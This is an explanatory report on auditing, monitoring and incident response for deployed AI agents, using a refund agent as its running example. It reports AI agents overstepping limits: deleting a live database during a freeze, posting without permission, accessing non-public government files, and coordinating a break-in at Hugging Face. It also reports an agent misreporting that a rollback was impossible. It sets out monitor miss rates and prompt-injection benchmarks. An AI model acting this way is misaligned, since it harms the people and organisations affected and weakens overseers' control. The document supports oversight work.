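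An auditor can also check whether the reasoning, the stated decision and the action agree. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) did this with models playing poker in a simulator. When Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its decision in a separate labelled line, its action contradicted that decision only 0.7% of the time. When a program inferred the decision from free text instead, the measured rate was 26.4%, mostly because the program picked up options the model had considered and rejected. The retailer should therefore have its agent record each decision in a separate field.

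In one run, 13.9% of Haiku's decisions broke a rule it had just restated in its reasoning. For example, it put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule to raise above about 22%, but then only matched the bet because its hand was "marginal". In a separate run, nearly all such errors were too cautious. The error rate fell to 6.8% when the model was told to apply the rule mechanically.

A refund agent could similarly write that a claim meets every condition and then refuse it. An auditor could find that mistake in the trace without knowing what caused it inside the model. But Wang's evidence comes from one game, and agents don't always act on what they write. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving through a simulated environment correctly reported in three cases that a direction was blocked, but chose it anyway.

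The harness writes the agent's reasoning into the trace, so the trace can also record that reasoning falsely or incompletely. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to describe runs whose logs contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor should use written reasoning to decide where to look, but base the verdict on tool results, approvals and payments.

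### Privacy, storage and legal exposure

A fuller record isn't always better. The refund agent's traces contain names, addresses, photographs and complaints that may mention illness or family trouble. Keeping all of this for years gives a thief more to steal and may conflict with privacy laws that require companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't establish which privacy measures would leave enough evidence for an audit.

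The retailer can apply the result about missing fields by listing its policies, identifying the fields needed to check each one, and keeping those fields for every run. To check the $200 rule, an auditor needs the order number, amount, approval, result and time, but not the customer's photograph. The photograph matters for a different policy, that the agent should refund only damaged goods.

Storage costs little for an agent like this. If a trace holds 100 kilobytes of text, 50,000 runs produce about 5 gigabytes a month. A second record like Dai and colleagues', which took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, would add about 14 gigabytes. Photographs, at three megabytes per run, would take up 150 gigabytes a month.

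**Tiered retention** means keeping different parts of a trace for different lengths of time. The retailer might delete photographs and full conversations after a few months, but keep amounts, approvals and configuration numbers until customers can no longer dispute a refund. The law may set a minimum period for some records. The retailer could also keep full traces for a random sample of runs and for any run a customer has disputed. If a customer complains after the first deletion, the retailer may be unable to fully reconstruct the case, so it should base that deletion date on how late complaints usually arrive.

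Deleting data normally breaks a hash chain, because the hashes no longer match what remains. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the sensitive contents separately in encrypted form and including only their hash in the chain. The system can later erase the contents without breaking the chain, and it records the erasure as a new entry. After an erasure, an auditor could still see that the system had allowed a refund, but could not read the complaint that led to it. The remaining hash can reveal simple data, though. Someone who suspects that a field held a particular email address can hash that address and check whether the hashes match, unless the system mixed a secret value into the original before hashing it.

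Restricting access reduces the risk from data the retailer has to keep. Staff who investigate payment errors may need amounts and approvals but not conversations. The few people who can open full traces should have to give a reason, and the system should record each access. Zhao recommends similar limits for the second record, which should contain only the fields the verdict requires.

Detailed records can also hurt the retailer's case in court, because a customer's lawyer may demand them and find mistakes that nobody had noticed. But the retailer may need the same records to show that it followed its policy or to answer a false accusation. It should set its deletion schedule in advance and suspend it for any run involved in a dispute. The retailer can face separate penalties if it destroys relevant records once a lawsuit is likely.

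## What can runtime monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

Good records let an auditor settle a dispute about a refund once somebody has raised it. But a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain, so the retailer also has to look for mistakes itself. Runtime monitoring means observing an agent in use to find failures, breaches of policy or changes in behaviour. The retailer can choose from six methods:

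| Method | Input | Timing | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on a tool call | The proposed call and current records | Before the action | Writing and correcting rules | A $340 refund without approval | A refund for an undamaged coat |
| Check on a sequence of actions | Earlier steps in the run | Before the action | Fuller records | A refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | A false claim from the real customer |
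| Model as grader | The text of the trace | Seconds later | Model fees | An exception that the policy doesn't allow | A convincing but false story |
| Drift detection | Rates over many runs | Days or weeks later | Reviewing samples | A jump in refunds after a model upgrade | A single wrong refund |
| Business outcomes | Payments, returned goods, complaints | Days or weeks later | Matching records from several systems | Refunds for goods that never came back | A wrongly refused customer who gives up |
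| Human review | Whatever the reviewer's screen shows | Before or after the action | About two minutes a run | A photograph of the wrong kettle | Mistakes in runs that nobody reads |

### Blocking an action or reporting it later

A blocking check holds an action until the check has finished. A reporting check lets the action go ahead and raises an alert afterwards. Blocking can prevent harm, but every customer has to wait for the check, and it will sometimes stop a valid refund.

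With a reporting check, the harm grows until somebody responds. Suppose a fault makes the agent overpay by $50 in one run out of ten. At about 70 runs an hour, the retailer loses $350 an hour. An hourly check would limit the loss to about $350 and a nightly check to about $8,400. If nobody noticed until the monthly accounts, the loss would be about $250,000.

The retailer should therefore use blocking checks for actions it can't easily undo. It can correct a note on an order the next day, but it can't recall an email and may never recover a refund. It could also hold each payment for an hour while a slower check runs, and the customer would still get an immediate reply.

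### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule compares a proposed tool call with the current records and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Companies can already buy or download software that does this. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls, describes a Microsoft toolkit that applies such rules to every tool call. The delay is small, about 8 milliseconds in Nian and colleagues' checking layer.

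Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four rules on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formed request, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of its failures, an agent running on GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The rules raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. After a rule blocked a forbidden action, the agent could often find a permitted one, but in one task the same rule kept blocking it and it failed every time.

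The rules varied in quality. The cancellation rule blocked 161 actions, all correctly, but the baggage rule blocked 42, only two of them correctly. These figures don't show how many violations the rules missed. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the rules on the same tasks, so the rules might work less well on new ones. In a retail version of the test, where the tools already enforced much of the policy, extra rules didn't help.

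The retailer also has to decide what happens if a rule crashes. In the airline test, the action still went ahead. That would be acceptable for looking up an order, but not for paying out $340.

A monitoring rule can stop being useful when engineers change the harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a trace in about seven microseconds and flags answers that are probably wrong. Its most useful check looked for badly formed tool calls. Once the harness gave the model a description of each tool's inputs, badly formed calls largely disappeared, and the monitor then did worse than flagging answers at random. It also couldn't detect an invented result when the agent hadn't called a tool, so it would miss a refund agent that told a customer "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool.

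### Checks on sequences of actions

Monitoring software can detect some violations only by checking earlier steps. For example, refunding $60 for a kettle to the wrong bank card looks normal until the software checks which card paid for the kettle.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Each rule required approval before one kind of risky action, such as paying money or deleting data. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. At the overall false-alarm rate, the rules would stop about 14,600 of the refund agent's runs every month.

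The records caused much of the problem with false alarms. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. Without approvals to look for, the rules flagged every risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues then refined the rule for payments to flag a transfer only if the payee hadn't appeared in earlier account data. False alarms from that rule fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison used only 25 ordinary runs, though a larger set of 700 also showed fewer false alarms.

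Customer-service records may suit these checks better. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer had explicitly given permission before the agent changed the database. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection there.

The study also shows why it matters whether a check can block a tool call. In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the last harmful call, but typically only one call earlier. In another 18%, the alarm came at the harmful call itself. Software could hold the call in both cases, but a person receiving an alert would have little time to read it. In the remaining 30%, no rule raised an alarm.

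### Models as graders

A model can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the agent accepted an excuse that the policy doesn't allow. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five graders on 5,219 recorded traces from four benchmarks. Four of the graders write an explanation with each verdict, while the fifth, JEV, only picks from fixed answers.

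| Grader | Share of flags that were right | Share of unsafe traces flagged | Median time per trace | Cost of 50,000 such traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77% | 79% | 1 second | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92% | 64% | 33 seconds | $744 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52% | 76% | 8 seconds | $66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 49% | 36 seconds | $418 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92% | 37% | 29 seconds | $244 |

The percentages are averages over the four benchmarks and exclude traces for which a grader gave no valid verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no valid verdict for 41% of traces, so its results are less impressive than they look.

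About half the traces in three of the benchmarks were unsafe, which is far more than a retailer should expect. In the fourth, MCPHunt, which follows sensitive data as it moves between systems, 22% were unsafe. JEV found 69% of the unsafe traces in MCPHunt and GLM-5.2 found 31%. Wang and Gao's figures imply that JEV also flagged about 17% of the safe traces and GLM-5.2 about 2%. If 0.1% of the refund agent's runs broke policy and these rates held, JEV would raise about 8,300 false alerts a month to find 35 violations, and GLM-5.2 would raise about 1,000 to find 16.

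It isn't clear whether graders do worse on long traces. Wang and Gao found that JEV and GLM-5.2 both scored lower on traces of more than 16 steps than on those of five to eight. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as graders and found that accuracy held up over long traces and that risks were easier to detect in later steps. Most of the long traces in Wang and Gao's data came from MCPHunt, so they may have been harder for reasons other than length.

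Filters built to catch harmful text are poor at monitoring agents. Chen and colleagues found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed specialised safety filters on tool-call traces. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), one such filter, Qwen3Guard-4B, averaged 40.8 out of 100 over six benchmarks of agent traces. Random guessing would score about 50 if half the traces were unsafe. These filters look for offensive or dangerous content, so they can miss errors such as a wrong refund, which an agent can make while writing politely.

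### Why are most alerts false?

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alerts when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the refund agent's 50,000 monthly runs break policy. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would produce:

violations: 50,000 × 0.001 = 50

true alerts: 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alerts: 49,950 × 0.01 ≈ 500

share of alerts that are real: 45/545 ≈ 8%

Staff would spend about 18 hours a month reading the alerts if each took two minutes. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only five true alerts. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 50 false alerts, so nearly half of all alerts would be true.

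The retailer could instead run a second check on each alert. Suppose this check confirms 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Another option is risk-based routing, which sends staff only the alerts that matter most. Suppose they read only alerts about refunds above $150, and these refunds account for 5% of runs but 40% of violations.

| Arrangement | True alerts read | False alerts read | Share real | Violations missed |
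|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 | 500 | 8% | 5 |
| Second check on every alert | 36 | 50 | 42% | 14 |
| Large refunds only | 18 | 25 | 42% | 32 |

The last two arrangements look equally precise to the people reading the alerts, but routing leaves more than twice as many violations unread. Routing makes more sense if staff handle large refunds before payment and the other alerts in a weekly batch. A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

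Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether to block the coding agent's actions, shows the same trade-off. gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a second stage cut false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

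A separate stress test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Anthropic drew its examples from real use, while the stress test used 128 constructed scenarios, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither result shows how often a similar grader would miss a wrong refund, so the retailer would have to measure that on its own labelled traces.

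A second stage can also save money. The retailer could run JEV on every trace for $10 and send only the flagged ones to GLM-5.2. At the MCPHunt error rates, this would cost about $135 a month instead of $744, but the 31% of violations that JEV misses would never reach GLM-5.2.

### Has the agent changed, or have the customers?

Rules and graders usually check one run at a time. Drift detection compares many runs with those from an earlier baseline period to find changes that no single run would reveal.

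A good baseline for the refund agent would cover several full weeks under one configuration. Reviewers should check a sample of the refunds from those weeks, because otherwise a mistake the agent has made since its release would count as normal. A baseline that moves forward every week can hide a slow change, since each week resembles the one before. A fixed baseline goes out of date as seasons and products change. The retailer can compare each week with both baselines.

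The retailer also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the agent gives refunds in 60% of its roughly 11,500 weekly runs, chance alone would rarely move the weekly rate by more than one percentage point. A two-point rise would therefore be statistically significant, but the cause might be a faulty batch of kettles rather than a change in the agent. The retailer should set the threshold according to how much a change could cost, and use a sequential test if it checks the figures every day.

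Watching only the overall refund rate can't separate a change in the agent from a change in its customers:

| Situation | Damage claims as share of all claims | Refund rate, damage claims | Refund rate, other claims | Overall refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| More damaged goods | 75% | 80% | 30% | 67.5% |
| More generous agent | 60% | 92.5% | 30% | 67.5% |

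The retailer therefore needs to track inputs (the kinds of claim), actions (refunds and their amounts) and outcomes (whether the refunds were correct). Comparing rates within each kind of claim helps, but the claims within a kind can also change, for example if more customers send blurred photographs. The retailer's weekly rerun of the same test complaints is more reliable. Those complaints don't change, so a consistent shift in decisions must come from the agent or the data it consults.

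Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, because someone has to establish whether each decision was right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites researchers' warnings that these judgements often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Participants in NIST's workshops also asked how to measure drift when staff keep intervening. If managers correct the refund agent every week, its results will reflect their corrections as well as its behaviour.

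Drift detection also misses rare failures. If policy violations doubled from 50 to 100 a month, they would still affect only 0.2% of runs, far too few to show in the overall refund rate.

### Comparing the agent's work with business outcomes

The retailer can also check what happened after the agent finished. If the agent refunded 2,000 returned items and the warehouse received 1,900, staff have 100 cases to investigate, although some parcels may still be in the post. This comparison doesn't rely on the agent's account, so it can reveal silent failures like those Reddy and colleagues found.

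Outcomes can mislead because they have many causes. Complaints might rise after the retailer shortens its returns deadline, even if the agent applies the new policy perfectly. Customer feedback may also be unrepresentative. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they're unhappy. A customer who received $100 too much would probably not report it.

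### Do people catch what they are asked to approve?

Human approval is the usual safeguard for large refunds, but people may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic had 1,053 testers use Claude Code and showed each one a single dangerous command among routine requests. Hyrax reports that 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's written plans, which suggests they read some of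 what it shows them.

Independent research also finds that people approve too much, but suggests that fatigue is not the only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that about 40% of these excessive actions went ahead when people had to approve every action. Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead.

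Most people in that group had chosen "ask", which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The session was short, so fatigue can't easily explain the result. The participants may have found the requests reasonable.

Unclear prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that pressure to finish work matters too. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust.

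The retailer could show the manager the amount, the evidence of damage and the refund policy on one screen, instead of a tool call and an "approve" button. It should also ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft favours sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people for review. To test whether managers check the refunds, the retailer could add a few invented ones with obvious faults to the queue each month, with payment disabled, and count how many the managers reject.

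### Should companies monitor with imperfect tools?

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, gives reasons for caution. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and it divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still pay the right amount? |
| Operational | Do its tools and logs work reliably? |
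| Human factors | Do customers and managers understand it? |
| Security | Is someone attacking or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and the retailer's policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it refuse some groups of customers more often? |

Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and shared terms are at an early stage. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do once a monitor had found something unusual. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. The report records experts' views and published research but includes no tests of monitoring tools.

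Studies published since then provide some of the missing error rates, but the rates are hard to compare because each study measured something different. Kekatos and colleagues counted successful attacks, Reddy and colleagues counted blocked actions, and Wang and Gao counted unsafe traces. None of these studies tested a monitor in a working business.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) agrees that the tools are immature but argues that companies should start anyway, with the closest monitoring for the riskiest agents. It cites Anthropic, which cut the extra computation for one of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. It is also concerned about the cost of keeping detailed logs. That may be a serious problem for a large bank, but much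 less so for the refund agent, whose text traces are small.

Critics reply that companies should limit what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that limits matter, but argue that they work only against failures that someone has predicted. The retailer can block refunds above $200, for example, but it may not foresee that the agent will start accepting photographs of the wrong product.

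The alert calculation is another reason to start now. Even if only 8% of the monitor's alerts were real, staff would find a violation for about every 24 minutes of reading. With random sampling, they would have to read about 1,000 runs to find one, which would take 33 hours. The retailer would still need a random sample to estimate how many violations the monitor misses.

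## How have failures of deployed agents been found and reconstructed?

When monitoring misses a failure, a company may learn of it from a customer, a victim or a later search of its own records, as four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show. The first two involved agents in ordinary use. The other two happened while OpenAI was training or testing its own agents, so they are better evidence about detection and delay than about how business agents fail.

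| Question | Replit, July 2025 | Meta, March 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the agent authorised to do? | Build an app, but make no changes during a freeze | Analyse a question for one employee | Research medical spending | Complete a cybersecurity test in isolation |
| What had the company tested? | Not published | Not published | The agent was itself under evaluation | The agents were themselves under evaluation |
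| What happened? | It deleted a live database | It posted bad advice, and an employee who followed it exposed data | It reached non-public files | Agents broke into another company |
| Who noticed? | The customer | Not published | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| How long did it take? | He noticed while still building the app | About two hours of exposure | Up to 54 days, then at least 29 more to tell the government | Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended |
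| Which records survived? | His conversation with the agent, a restorable database | Not published | Records of the agent's runs, the government's logs | Agents' messages and actions |
| What changed? | Replit separated development and live databases | Meta held a security review | OpenAI promised immediate notification | OpenAI searched earlier runs for similar incidents |

Neither of the first two companies has published what it tested beforehand, so these cases can't show whether better tests would have prevented the failures.

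Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, described in public posts how he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Like a refund limit written only in a prompt, his instruction relied on the agent to follow it.

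### A failure that passed through a person

At Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed its advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the access lasted over two hours and that Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours. Both accounts draw on press reports.

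The agent didn't need access to the data to cause its exposure. Even a complete trace of the agent's actions might have shown only an unauthorised forum post, with the change that exposed the data recorded in another system under the employee's name. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent exposed the data, which leaves out the employee who could have checked its advice before acting on it. Similarly, if the refund agent misstated the returns policy to a member of staff and she issued the refund herself, the agent's refund records would look normal. An investigator would have to connect her payment to the agent's advice.

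### How long did detection and notification take?

The Medicare case has an unusually detailed public timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events from them. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

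| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| Internal record to the email telling the government | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 35.5 hours |
| First reading to taking the portal offline | About 4 days |

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but may have found it earlier, so the first interval is a maximum and the second is a minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days.

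OpenAI found the Medicare breach in old records while reviewing training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The revelation that its agents had broken into Hugging Face had prompted the review, which covered billions of runs. Evidence of the Medicare breach had already existed since June.

OpenAI then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day. They rated the incident low impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on 19 September. A retailer could lose time the same way if the vendor of its agent sent a warning to the general customer-service address. The contract should name a contact for incidents, and the retailer should occasionally send a test message to check that someone responds.

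Services Australia also searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported, and was still searching on 18 September. If the agency had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost those from 19 June the day before. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the American federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warns that even retained logs may be useless if they lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries.

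In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". An early notice may contain mistakes, but it lets the recipient preserve logs and close the weakness while the investigation continues.

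Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations from its own review on 10 November but withheld the findings. Outsiders therefore know more about who exchanged emails than about what the investigators concluded.

### What can outside reviewers reconstruct?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

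METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Reconstructing this required records from the whole group, not just one agent's trace.

Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours. Reviewers can sample the messages or search them with software, but either method may miss a rare message that explains what happened.

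METR was more cautious about why the agents acted as they did, concluding that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Motive is harder to establish than actions because much of the evidence is the agents' own writing, which may leave out what influenced them. Outside reviewers also depend on the records the developer kept and agrees to share.

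### How does an incident become evidence?

The "script" in the title of TechRadar's December 2026 article is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published on 16 October. It extends the general advice in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies wrote *Key Practices* mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but companies that deploy agents can use much of it too.

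The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions directed by an attacker don't count. If the refund agent knowingly paid more than a manager had approved, that could be a control incident, but not if hidden instructions in a customer's email caused the payment. The retailer should investigate both cases, as well as ordinary mistakes such as refusing a valid claim.

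NIST plans broader guidance that may cover these mistakes. It is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop also wanted clearer responsibilities across vendors and better access to evidence.

The disputed coat refund, in which the agent paid $340 on an approval for $240, shows how the retailer could use an incident.

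To preserve the records, the retailer should first suspend automatic deletion for the run, then save the trace, the approval log, the payment ledger and a copy of configuration 14. The October practices specifically include rejected tool calls, such as the agent's blocked first attempt to pay the $340.

The retailer also has to prevent more losses while it investigates. It could have staff issue all refunds above $200 and keep the agent running for everything else. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations may shut down more of a system than necessary when they can't establish how far an incident extends.

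To reproduce the run, engineers should replay the case in configuration 14 with real payments disabled. One correct replay would prove little, because if the agent repeats the mistake in 10% of replays, there is still a 12% chance that 20 replays will all be correct. Thirty replays would reduce that chance to about 4%. Engineers can test the refund tool more directly by sending it a $340 request with a $240 approval.

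Several causes contributed to the failure. The original request was for a full refund, the agent retried the blocked amount, and the tool accepted an approval for a smaller amount. Nobody compared the payment with the approval until the monthly accounts. Blaming only the model would leave the tool's fault uncorrected. The October practices recommend that people verify key facts, and that any model used to cross-check them come from a different model family from the agent's.

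The retailer should also check whether the same fault caused losses other than the coat, by comparing every refund above $200 under configuration 14 with the amount approved. This might find overpayments that no customer reported.

After fixing the tool, engineers should check that it rejects approvals for smaller amounts, for other orders and for refunds already paid. They should also replay the whole run to see what the agent does after a rejection. The October practices recommend replaying an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. The retailer should keep these tests separate from its random sample of live runs, because tests chosen from past failures can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

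One overpayment disproves the retailer's claim that the tool blocks every refund above the approved amount. It doesn't by itself disprove the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds breach policy, since the agent may have issued 50,000 refunds that month. But the second claim relied partly on the tool, so the retailer should suspend that claim until the search for similar payments is complete. In any new claim, the retailer should name the repaired configuration and record the incident that prompted the change.

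The October practices also advise organisations to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them. The TechRadar author argues that the guidance still leaves victims exposed. His company sells security services, but the Medicare case supports his concern, because Services Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it about the incident.

### Why can't public incidents give a failure rate?

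Public reports rarely give the total number of failures or the number of runs. The number of published incidents depends on four quantities:

published incidents = runs × failure rate × share detected × share published

Suppose two retailers' agents each make 500 wrong refunds a month. The first retailer detects 80% of them and publishes 5% of those, which gives 20 public incidents. The second detects 10% and publishes 2% of those, which gives one. Judged by public incidents, the first retailer's agent would look 20 times worse, even though both agents made the same number of wrong refunds.

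How soon an incident is disclosed also depends on whom it affects. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of model misalignment. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them, although OpenAI had known about it since August. OpenAI's disclosure framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a slower track, so the published reports may be least complete for the incidents outsiders most need to know about. A TechRadar writer counts about 30 disclosed cases, compared with more than 80 in his own tally.

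Even when the number of runs is known, a failure rate applies to ordinary use only if those runs represent it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to the refund agent's 50,000 monthly runs and predict 4,100 such incidents.

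Most public records also omit near misses. The October practices define these as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. They ask organisations to share near misses voluntarily with the American government. Eurasia Review argues for a common international format that records the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed.

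The retailer can collect this information about its own agent. Suppose the refund tool blocks 400 payments above the approved amount in a month, and one gets through. A public database would contain at most that one overpayment. The retailer could see that the agent had tried 401 times, and that it was relying almost entirely on the tool to prevent losses.

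## What do laws and standards require, and who can attest to it?

The retailer's own records show that the refund tool blocked 400 payments and let one through, but a customer, a business partner or a regulator can't see those records. A law can force the retailer to keep such evidence and show it to officials. Everyone else has to rely on someone who has examined the evidence and will vouch for it.

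### When is an agent high-risk under EU law?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text in full.

The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, so agents have no high-risk category of their own. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

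A hiring agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. An agent that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that scores applicants' suitability almost certainly wouldn't. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before release and register the system.

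Ordinary refunds aren't on the list, so the refund agent falls outside the high-risk rules. It could become high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers may pay by instalments, because that involves assessing their creditworthiness. Using it to rate the performance of the staff who approve refunds could also make it high-risk. The retailer would then have a provider's legal duties, even if it had bought the agent from a vendor. The vendor would have to supply documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

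Some lighter duties still apply to the refund agent. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and the retailer must help its staff learn about AI.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products. The European Union said it delayed the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

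Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A vendor that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell the same agent to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

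The exemption suits machines better than agents whose models and prompts change every few months. A new model could well be a significant design change, while a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt probably isn't. The regulation doesn't discuss such cases. A vendor that relies on the exemption will need its configuration history to show what has changed.

### What must the companies behind a hiring agent do?

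Suppose an employer buys a hiring agent from a vendor. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

| Article | Who | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the agent so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
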